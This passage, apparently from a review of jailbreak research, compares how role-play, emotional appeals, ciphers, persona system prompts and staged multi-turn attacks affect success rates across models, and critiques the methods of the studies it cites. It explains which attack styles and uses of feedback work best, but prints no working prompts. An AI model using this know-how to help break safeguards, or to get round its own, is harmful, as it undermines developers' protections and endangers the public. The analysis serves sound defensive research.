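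These averages mostly reflect ciphers, which make up two thirds of the jailbreaks. Weaker models often could not decode the question, and the loss fell gradually as models got better at decoding. The loss from role-play and prompt injection (text that poses as instructions from the developer or the system) instead dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10 per cent in the more capable models, probably because a persona or a scene leaves the question in plain language, with nothing to decode. Length still seems to matter, since among the nine jailbreaks without ciphers, those that added more text tended to cause larger losses.

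Poor answers are therefore becoming a less important reason for role-play prompts to fail. The probability of success is *p* = *w* × *a*, where *w* is the chance that the model attempts a real answer and *a* is the chance that such an answer is useful. Suppose a framing gets an attempt half the time, and the model's answers would be useful 80 per cent of the time without a jailbreak. If the framing reduces the model's ability by a third, *p* is about 27 per cent; if it reduces it by 8 per cent, *p* is about 37 per cent. With a capable model, the result depends mainly on *w*, which refusal training and safeguards affect.

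Zhu and colleagues' evidence for this has limits. They studied one company's models and assumed that results on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. They also measured ability separately from whether a jailbreak works, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current safeguard classifiers. Multiple-choice tests may understate the loss of ability in weak models, because random guessing gets some answers right.

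Jailbreaks may also affect performance differently on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals carried out open-ended biology research with tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40 per cent on average. Each of the four that did not use ciphers reduced it by more than 10 per cent, though the researchers had adapted the prompts to this setting themselves, and a more careful adaptation might have reduced it less.

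## How success rates differ between models

The same framing can nearly always fail on one model and nearly always work on another. In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues sent prompts from online communities to nine commercial models and recorded a success rate of 2.0 per cent. In the Safety Relay study, by contrast, role-play framing lowered the refusal rates of four small open models from 41–99 per cent to 0–10 per cent. Differences between the models explain only part of this gap, because the studies also used different prompts and counted successes differently.

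### Community prompts on commercial models

Gasmi and colleagues built a system called PrompTrend that searched Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums from January to May 2025. It found 352 candidate prompts, of which software could read 312, and 198 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the altered versions to four OpenAI models and five Claude models. The table shows the alteration that worked best in each of the study's eight categories.

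| Alteration | Success rate, all models | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 4.9% | 11.2% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Padding with harmless text | 4.4% | 9.3% (Claude 4 Opus) |
| Presenting the request as theory | 3.7% | 7.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Role-play | 3.5% | 8.7% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Claim of expertise | 3.4% | 7.9% (Claude 4 models) |
| Base64 | 2.7% | 4.3% (GPT-4) |
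| Standard jailbreak opening | 2.6% | 3.8% (several models) |
| ROT13, a simple letter cipher | 1.2% | 1.8% (OpenAI models) |

Emotional manipulation had the highest success rate, but padding was only half a percentage point behind, and that difference could be chance. Some of the apparent effect of emotion may therefore come from adding text of any kind. The 3.5 per cent success rate for role-play is also hard to interpret, because the collected prompts were already attempted jailbreaks and role-play was the most common type among those from Reddit. Some prompts may already have had a role-play scene before another was added.

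Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models did worse than older ones such as Claude Haiku (0.9 per cent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.3 per cent). Gasmi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may have made the newer Claude models easier to attack. However, five models from one company are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of other changes between versions, and the opposite trend at OpenAI counts against a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack.

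### Problems with the 2.0 per cent figure

A keyword filter graded the clear cases in this study, and people reviewed the ambiguous ones. They classed 52.9 per cent of replies as blocked and 44.9 per cent as neutral, which covered both ambiguous answers and partial compliance. If one neutral reply in twenty gave real help, the true success rate would be more than twice the reported rate. Three annotators agreed fairly well when they labelled a sample of 2,000 neutral replies, but their agreement does not measure how much help those replies contained.

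The paper also reports 199,368 tests, although testing 198 prompts in 71 versions on nine models would take only about 126,500. Gasmi and colleagues attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, so they may have tested all 312 readable prompts, including near-duplicates. In that case, a prompt that circulated in several similar forms would have counted several times.

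Another table in the paper sorts the prompts by a risk score and gives success rates of 11.27 per cent for low-risk prompts and 16.90 per cent for moderate-risk prompts. Both are far above the overall rate of even the most vulnerable model. The table covers 22,152 tests, one for each altered prompt (312 × 71). The rates are probably higher because an altered prompt counted as a success if it worked on any of the nine models. With an average of 2.0 per cent per model, that method could give a rate as high as 18 per cent. If so, the table is consistent with the overall figure but does not show the chance of success on any particular model.

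### Judges, prompts and safeguards

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. The Safety Relay figures of 0 to 10 per cent are refusal rates, while the 2.0 per cent reported by Gasmi and colleagues is the rate of clear harmful compliance. If they had counted every reply short of a refusal as a success, as some early jailbreak studies did, they would have reported a 46.9 per cent success rate from the same data. Compared by refusals alone, the difference is much smaller but still large, with the commercial models blocking about half of the attempts and the small open models almost none.

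The prompts differed as well. The Safety Relay study used four complete role-play framings. PrompTrend's average covers whatever people had posted, including prompts that may never have worked, and many of the 71 alterations could have made a working prompt less effective. Developers could also have read the same forums and trained their models on the prompts before the test.

A commercial service may also have a safeguard classifier or other filter around the model, while an open model on a researcher's own computer usually has only its training. Gasmi and colleagues used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. Part of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results may therefore come from Microsoft's filter.

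### Training and model size

The same attack can have very different success rates on two models of the same size. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three automated attacks, which search for wording that gets past a given model, on seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. One attack succeeded on 2 per cent of requests with Llama-2-7B and 96 per cent with Vicuna-7B. Vicuna's developers built it from Llama 2, so the two models share their pretraining, and the difference must come mainly from what each team did afterwards. Newer models weren't necessarily harder to break, as the same attack succeeded on 88 per cent of requests with Llama-3-8B.

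*Say It Differently* is more useful for comparing model sizes because it includes seven models from one family, Qwen2.5. The study took 512 harmful prompts from three public collections and used GPT-4.1 to rewrite each in eleven styles, including angry, polite, fearful and pleading. Sixteen models answered the original and rewritten prompts at temperature 0, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was harmful. The table shows results for the 200 prompts from HarmBench.

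| Model | Original wording | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 28.0% |
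| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 28.5% |

Larger Qwen models were generally harder to jailbreak, with some exceptions between neighbouring sizes, but size is a poor predictor of resistance across model families. Phi-4-mini has less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, yet the rewritten prompts succeeded on 7 per cent of requests with Phi and 63 per cent with Llama. A developer's choices in safety training can evidently matter more than a large difference in size.

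### The tone of a request

*Say It Differently* reports that rewriting prompts in different styles raised success rates by as much as 57 percentage points. That figure seems to compare one try in the original wording with eleven tries, one in each style. The rewritten prompts succeeded on 36.1 per cent of HarmBench requests on average across the sixteen models, but no single style exceeded 13.8 per cent. These results can both be right only if the 36.1 per cent figure counts a request as successful when at least one style worked.

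A user who chooses one tone gets a success rate closer to those for single styles. On HarmBench, the curious, fearful and compassionate styles succeeded 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and the scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive styles less than 3 per cent. Desperate pleading, the style most like a typical emotional appeal, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The original wording averaged 10.4 per cent, so eight of the eleven styles appear to have done worse.

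On JailbreakHub, a collection drawn from the forum prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered, prompts in their original wording had an average success rate of 32.1 per cent, while the rate for every rewritten style was below 13 per cent. Rewriting may have made prompts that already worked less effective, but the comparison is uncertain because the paper may have calculated the two sets of rates differently, which could also produce a gap that large.

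It is also unclear why fear works so much better than desperation. The rewriting may have changed what the prompts asked for as well as their tone. A curious or frightened person is likely to ask how a danger works, while a desperate one is likely to ask for something usable, and Jordan found that models answer requests for explanations far more readily than requests for something usable.

Style changed which requests succeeded. The fearful versions succeeded on 13.2 per cent of HarmBench requests, and the original wording had failed on most of these (9.7 per cent of all requests). Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases and translations.

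The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled prompts in a neutral tone before giving them to the models. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate for JailbreakHub prompts from 60.9 to 7.0 per cent, far below the 49.4 per cent for the original prompts with no added style. The neutral rewriting must therefore have removed more than the tone, although the researchers take such drops as evidence that style had caused the successes.

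### The same model with another personality

Success rates also vary within a single model. Park and colleagues created attack prompts for 50 harmful requests with each model in its default setting. They then reused the same prompts after adding a system prompt that gave the model one of five personalities, based on the Big Five traits from psychology and unrelated to safety. They set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation and used GPT-4 as the judge.

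Here are the success rates for one of the three attacks.

| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
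| Mistral-7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

A conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2 to 58 per cent, or from one successful request to 29. One of the personalities also lowered another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, from 54 per cent by default to 2 per cent. Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded in any setting, so the personalities did not act as jailbreaks on their own.

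Park and colleagues stress that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all six settings, including the default, were equally vulnerable, at least one of the other five would still have a higher success rate than the default by chance about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is more informative, because an increase from one success to 29 at temperature 0 is unlikely to be chance.

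No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious one raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points under one attack, 4 under another and none under the third. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, the researchers tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate from the default 14 per cent to 64 per cent, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it to 4 per cent.

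The wording of the personality description also affected the success rate. The researchers tested ten paraphrases of each description on Llama-2-13B and emphasized that the traits kept the same order, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest. But for all five traits, the paraphrases had a higher average success rate than the original description. The original agreeable description seemed to protect the model, with a rate of 6 per cent against the default 14 per cent. Its paraphrases averaged 18.4 per cent, which would suggest that an agreeable personality makes the model more vulnerable.

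These changes were also visible in the model's activations. Park and colleagues used activations recorded just before the reply to fit a direction that separated successful attempts from failed ones. Across the six settings, the average position along this direction correlated at 0.94 with the success rate. The correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the direction to the users' role prompts. They did not test whether moving the activations changes the outcome, so the direction can predict success but has not been shown to cause it.

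To compare how stable different models are, they propose a score:

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)

where the rates run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is taken over the default and the five personalities. A score of 1 means that the setting makes no difference. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally vulnerable by default, at 88 and 90 per cent, but their scores are 0.881 and 0.621. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Vicuna has the highest in the group, 0.977, because the attack nearly always works on it.

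Companies routinely add a system prompt to models in their products. A jailbreak that works in one app may fail in another that uses the same model, and testing the model without a system prompt may not predict either result. The experiment used small, fairly old open models and machine-optimized attacks, so the effect could be smaller for current commercial models and handwritten role-play.

### Why known prompts stop working

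When a jailbreak spreads online, developers see it too, and they can train the model to refuse it or train a classifier to recognize it. OpenAI's November 2023 update made most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested less effective. More recently, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure how well the model resists other techniques.

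Developers can find jailbreaks before they appear online. OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own systems to find universal jailbreaks, then used them to improve GPT-5.6's defences. A prompt can therefore stop working even if nobody has reported it, because the developer has already blocked a similar one.

Some of the decline would happen even without a patch. People share the prompts that did best on a particular model at a particular time, and some of those succeeded partly by luck, so their average success rate will tend to fall on later attempts.

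A prompt's success may also depend on characteristics of the model it was written for. Gasmi and colleagues found that only 12 of their 71 alterations (16.9 per cent) succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time in more than one model family. Elsewhere the paper describes this figure as the share of successful prompts that transfer, but it is a share of alterations, and the 2 per cent threshold is no higher than the study's average success rate. Prompts from Discord succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time on Claude models and 1.6 per cent on OpenAI's, while prompts from GitHub succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time on Claude models and 1.8 per cent on OpenAI's. Replacing the model behind a chatbot can have a similar effect to moving the prompt to a competitor's product, even if the chatbot's name stays the same.

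Old methods can still work, though. In a 2026 test of 23 models, a combination of long-known techniques fully broke every model at least once except Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Even if a particular prompt stops working, the technique behind it may still work when reworded or combined with others, especially on models whose developers have done less to defend them.

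### Models released in late 2026

The newest models from the leading companies are harder to jailbreak in the areas their developers consider most dangerous. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to new safety training and says it also holds over longer sequences of actions.

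The 91.5 per cent figure combines all the jailbreaks in the test set, so it does not show how often role-play or emotional appeals succeed. It also measures only refusal, so some of the remaining replies may have contained little useful help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has separate sections for static jailbreaks and for those that take several turns. A single role-play prompt counts as static. A fixed set of such prompts can show whether known jailbreaks still work, but it can't measure resistance to new ones.

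The safeguards switched on during a test can greatly affect its result, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with and without OpenAI's biological classifiers, using requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

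A test of the finished product alone would have missed this problem, because the classifiers hid the weakness in the model's own refusals. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received the updated versions with the repair on 6 November, so success rates measured under the same model name could have differed greatly within about a week. SecureBio's summary does not describe these requests as role-play or emotional appeals, and the result applies to only one kind of biological request.

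Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A role-play prompt on either subject could therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos even though the underlying model responds to personas in the same way.

Developers also change the rules between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same kinds of risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5, but allowed it to search source code for vulnerabilities. Once a developer allows a request, answering it no longer counts as a jailbreak, so a success rate can change even if the model's resistance to framing stays the same.

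Developers and attackers may disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Neither OpenAI's cybersecurity figures nor SecureBio's biology test covers Gemini 4, Google's current model. Results in these two fields are also a weak guide to other subjects, such as fraud or harassment, because developers have concentrated their strongest classifiers on cybersecurity and biology. On other subjects, whether a role-play prompt works may depend much more on the model's own training.

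## How staged attacks differ from a single reframed prompt

A success rate for a role-play prompt usually covers one message and one reply. But a user whose prompt fails can revise it, continue the conversation or ask for something smaller first. The success rate of this kind of staged attack depends on both the model and how long the attacker keeps trying.

### Four measures of difficulty

Jailbreaking a model can be difficult in four ways, and researchers often report only one. Skill is what the attacker needs to know about language models or the subject of the request. Time is how long the attacker works before succeeding or giving up. The number of queries is how many messages the attacker sends, including those that fail. The chance of success is the probability of getting harmful compliance with a given amount of skill, time and queries. Even a success rate within *k* tries, which fixes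 the number of queries, omits how much skill and time each try took.

Success rate and time to jailbreak can rank the same systems differently. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to jailbreak four specially protected versions of a small Llama model. They succeeded least often against the RR defence, on 51.7 per cent of requests, but those successes took only 13.9 minutes on average. Against the LAT defence, they succeeded on 75.4 per cent of requests, but took longer, averaging 17.3 minutes. These averages leave out failed attempts, and each attempt had a 30-minute limit, so they underestimate how long a typical request would take.

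Skill mattered more when the request needed specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested a model from which they had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and found it hard to make progress in 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The success rate was still lower than against any of the four defences. The researchers suspect attackers would need expertise in the subject to do better.

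### What stages add

In a single-prompt attack, the model reads one message, along with any system prompt. In a staged attack, it reads each new message together with everything that came before. In *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of staged attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write this as

*r*ₜ = M(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *q*ₜ is the attacker's message at turn *t*, *r*ₜ is the reply from the model M, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point, including the model's own replies.

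Earlier turns in a conversation can change how the model responds to a request. They may establish a topic, a role or a cooperative tone, and the model's previous answers become part of the text it continues. *SoK* (2026), a review of staged jailbreaks, separates two possible explanations. A long conversation may weaken refusal whatever it is about, or the order and content of the messages may matter even when the length stays the same. To tell these apart, its experiments include conversations of similar length that do not build towards the harmful request.

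Staging can also spread the harmful purpose over several messages. Each message may look harmless, so a classifier that checks them one at a time could miss a purpose that is obvious from the whole conversation. A single reframed prompt has to contain the entire request, which exposes it to both the model and a classifier.

Finally, the attacker gets feedback. A refusal shows which message failed, and a partial answer shows what the model will discuss. This informs the attacker, unlike the other two additions, which change the model's input.

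A user can get feedback without a long conversation by revising a failed prompt and sending the new version in a fresh chat. An attacker can also write every message of a long conversation in advance and send them all regardless of the replies, which uses no feedback. The number of turns is therefore a poor guide to which of these advantages an attacker had.

### An invented example of feedback

Suppose an attack has three stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and all three must succeed. The attacker can send at most nine messages. These numbers are invented only to show how feedback affects the result.

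An attacker without feedback has to send all three messages and see whether the final answer is useful. One run succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Nine messages allow three runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5³)³ = 33.0%

An attacker with feedback can see that a stage has failed and try it again before moving on. With up to three tries per stage, each stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, and the whole run succeeds with probability

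(1 − 0.5³)³ = 67.0%

Feedback doubles the chance of success. An attacker who uses it sends 4.6 messages on average, compared with 7.9 for one who repeats full runs and stops at the first success.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, a stage has the same chance of success each time, the attacker can recognise a failure, and a failed try does not undo earlier progress. Real conversations often don't meet these assumptions. A refusal stays in the context and may make another refusal more likely, but an attacker who learns from it may write a better message.

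The result also depends on what the attacker can do after a failure. The next table keeps the same three stages and nine messages.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Make three full runs, without knowing which stage failed | 33.0% |
| Start again from the first stage after any failure | 46.5% |
| Try each stage up to three times | 67.0% |
| Retry any stage until the messages run out | 91.0% |

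In this example, a defender who hides which stage failed cuts the attacker's chance of success from 67 to 33 per cent. Ending the conversation after a failure, so the attacker has to start again, cuts it to 46.5 per cent. Hiding failures is difficult in practice because a refusal is feedback, and sincere users need to know when the model has declined to help.

Li and colleagues' tests of the CYGNET defence give a rough idea of how much ending the conversation helps. CYGNET's public chat page stops a conversation when it detects harmful content, but the red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. They succeeded on 70.4 per cent of requests before any such interruption and on a further 7.1 per cent only after one. Ending the conversation would therefore have prevented some jailbreaks, but most either never triggered the detector or succeeded before it reacted.

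Dividing an attack into stages helps when each stage is much easier than the whole request, or when no single prompt has a reasonable chance of success. It is not an advantage in itself. In the example, one full run of the staged attack has a 12.5 per cent chance of success. A single prompt with the same chance would succeed at least once in nine tries 69.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the staged attack with three tries per stage.

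### Professional and novice attackers in 2024

Before Li and colleagues' study, researchers had tested defences mainly with automated single-prompt attacks, and the reported attack success rates against some defences were close to zero. Li and colleagues used 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three red-teamers worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and most of them had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. A jailbreak counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

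| Defence | Human red-teamers | At least one automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% |

For the first three defences, the last column gives the share of requests on which at least one of six automated attacks succeeded. CYGNET's figure comes from its developers' tests, possibly with a different system prompt, so the two numbers in that row are not directly comparable.

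The paper's best-known claim is that humans succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in single digits. This holds for CYGNET and for LAT, where no individual automated attack exceeded 5.8 per cent. It does not hold for RR, against which humans succeeded about half the time, or for DERTA, which was already vulnerable to automated attacks. Still, the red-teamers did much better than the automated attacks on every defence, and they broke CYGNET more often than RR even though automated attacks succeeded less often against CYGNET. A low success rate for automated attacks therefore did not show that a defence would resist skilled people.

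The comparison does not isolate the effect of using several messages. The red-teamers had up to 90 minutes of expert time per request, no limit on queries and a choice of three temperatures. The automated attacks used a single turn, and two of the six had access to the model's internals, which the humans did not. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison. They report that 91.6 per cent of successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, but the red-teamers could use as many as they liked. A better test would have had the same people attack the same requests with only one message, which the researchers suggest for future work.

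Role-play and emotional framing can also be part of a staged attack. One of the seven tactics in the researchers' classification covers fictional, urgent and emotionally charged scenarios. In a later survey, several red-teamers said that fiction, usually one of their most reliable methods, had worked less well against some of these defences. Others still had considerable success with it, sometimes against the same defence.

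A user study by Yu and colleagues, published the same year, tested people with far less experience. The researchers classed half of the 92 participants as novices because they rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below on a ten-point scale. All of the participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they wanted and learn from each response, but they had to start a new conversation each time so that earlier messages would not influence the model.

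Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and 21 then made only minor changes. None of these attempts worked. Many novices later succeeded with framings they devised themselves, including claims that the story would protect someone. Every participant who made such a claim got at least one detailed answer. The self-rated experts generally did better, and some novices got only refusals. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

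The study shows that a persistent beginner could jailbreak a widely used model of the time. However, the participants tried only one request on one model, and that request, to write a fake news story, requires no specialist knowledge. The study also did not fix the number of tries, so the results do not show how likely a beginner's first framed prompt was to work.

Yu and colleagues then automated the revision. A language model rewrote 766 failed prompts from the study, guided by the target model's replies, and 729 of them eventually succeeded. Automation reduced the need for skill but potentially used many more queries, since each prompt could go through up to 100 rounds.

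Neither study establishes how much staging adds. Li and colleagues compared multi-message attacks by skilled people with single-message automated attacks. Yu and colleagues compared people with different levels of experience, but did not compare conversations with single prompts.

### Staged attacks under equal conditions

Even comparisons between staged attacks can be misleading if each method has its own budget and judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by running five published methods on 159 HarmBench requests, first with settings based on the original papers and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different automated judges agreed.

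These are the success rates on GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in the last column.

| Method | Original settings | Capped budget | Three judges agree | Both controls | Both controls, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
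| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 25.2% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8 to 30.8 per cent when the researchers capped its budget, so about half of its apparent success came from extra attempts. FITD's rate fell from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent when the same replies counted as successes only if three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, CoA looked strongest under the original settings, but Crescendo rose from second weakest to strongest when both controls were applied.

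Requiring three judges to agree may understate the success rates, because a harmful reply is not counted if even one judge misses it. This affects estimates of how often each method works more than comparisons between methods. Even with the controls, the best method succeeded on 67.3 per cent of requests with GPT-4o and 25.2 per cent with GPT-5, using no more than ten exchanges.

The results also give some support to the idea that feedback matters. Crescendo and XTeaming, which did best under both controls, write each new message after seeing the conversation so far. The other three methods plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something fails. On GPT-4o, Crescendo and XTeaming succeeded on 59.8 to 67.3 per cent of requests, and the other three on 17.6 to 44.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and XTeaming may do better because they make better use of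 the model's replies, though the methods differ in other ways too.

One study replaced parts of the Crescendo attack, one at a time, with their equivalents from another method to find out which mattered most. Changing how Crescendo wrote messages lowered its success considerably. Changing how it revised failed messages, or how it decided when to retry or start over, had a more moderate effect. Repeated runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as runs that each used a different strategy. Random variation between runs seems to have provided much of the variety the more elaborate method was designed to create.

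*MT-JailBench* has no single-prompt baseline, so it can show which staged methods work best under the same conditions, but not whether any of them would outperform a good role-play prompt given ten tries.

### Whether several turns are better than one

Many studies that compare staged attacks with single prompts give the staged attack more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), which uses a language model to write and revise attacks, reports success rates of 86 per cent over five turns and 35 per cent with one. It attributes the increase to gradual steering and feedback. But if all requests were equally difficult, five independent tries at 35 per cent each would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a conversation from that of having five tries.

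*MultiBreak* provides some of the strongest evidence that spreading an attack over several turns makes it more likely to succeed. The researchers trained language models to write attack conversations of two to six messages and compared them with single prompts for the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns increased. In the five subject categories where single prompts had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. The messages were written in advance, so feedback during the conversation cannot explain the increase.

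However, the researchers' comparison favoured the conversations over the single prompts. They kept conversations that had already succeeded against several models, while a different system wrote the single prompts. They also highlighted the categories where single prompts scored lowest. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance and would have risen in any new test. A smaller experiment on 50 new requests did not select conversations based on their success.

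| Model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains here are much smaller, between about 3 and 13 percentage points, and on Llama the longer conversations did worse than the shorter ones. With only 50 requests, a single-prompt rate of 8 per cent is four successes. The judges add uncertainty too. In a human check of the main benchmark, one automated judge wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless replies from two of the models, and another agreed with the human labels on only about 14 per cent of those models' replies.

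Condensing a conversation into one message tests whether the separate turns are necessary. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to combine the attacker's messages from each of the 537 successful conversations published by Li and colleagues into a single prompt. They tried three formats on four models and graded the replies with a version of the StrongREJECT judge.

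| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range across formats | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 17.5 percentage points compares the best of three single prompts with one conversation. Individual formats ranged from 7.8 points worse than the conversation to 14.3 points better. The condensed prompts therefore kept most of the original success rate but did not consistently improve on it.

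The condensed prompts did not always draw answers as harmful as those from the original conversations. On GPT-4o mini, the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score fell from 31.7 per cent to between 15.6 and 22.9 per cent. Ha and colleagues also found that some tactics worked better in a single message, while others, such as asking the model to continue after a refusal, seemed to depend on the conversation. Each condensed format got past the classifier Llama Guard less often than the original conversations did, at 56.6 to 58.5 per cent against 66.1 per cent, although the paper's introduction describes the condensed prompts as better at getting past safeguard models.

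The comparison may have favored the single, condensed prompts over the original conversations. The red-teamers had written their messages in response to other models, so a later message might not fit what GPT-4o or Mistral had just said. The judge also assessed only the last reply in a conversation, whereas a condensed prompt asked for all the answers at once.

More importantly, the condensed prompts came from a staged process. Skilled people had already spent time finding messages that worked, and the rules only repackaged those messages. Attackers may need feedback to discover an attack even if they can then carry it out with a single message.

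An experiment in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one AI agent by trial and error to jailbreak another, fits this explanation. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's highest success rate during training was 73.1 per cent with one message and 77.4 per cent with up to three. The single-message version was allowed a longer text but did not use the extra length. Both versions learned from large numbers of earlier attempts, so extra turns within the attack added little.

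In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) prepared jailbreaks whose content could be sent in either one message or several, and found that the form affected both their success rates and the performance of filters based on language models. Ingebretsen, one of the researchers, stressed on LessWrong that a model that resisted the single message would not necessarily resist the conversation, and vice versa. The study's method extended an earlier attack that disguised words with a cipher, so the size of the effect may be different for role-play, where the request stays readable.

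*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares the two forms using much newer models and attacks that people wrote for a public contest. Participants tried to persuade an AI payment agent at a simulated bank to make payments that its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of these attacks on 14 models, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full sequence. An attack succeeded only if the agent made a forbidden payment, so no judge had to interpret its reply.

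These results cover the bank's three intermediate levels of restriction, which allowed some payments but not others. They exclude tests with an additional check on each payment.

| Type of attack | Last message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
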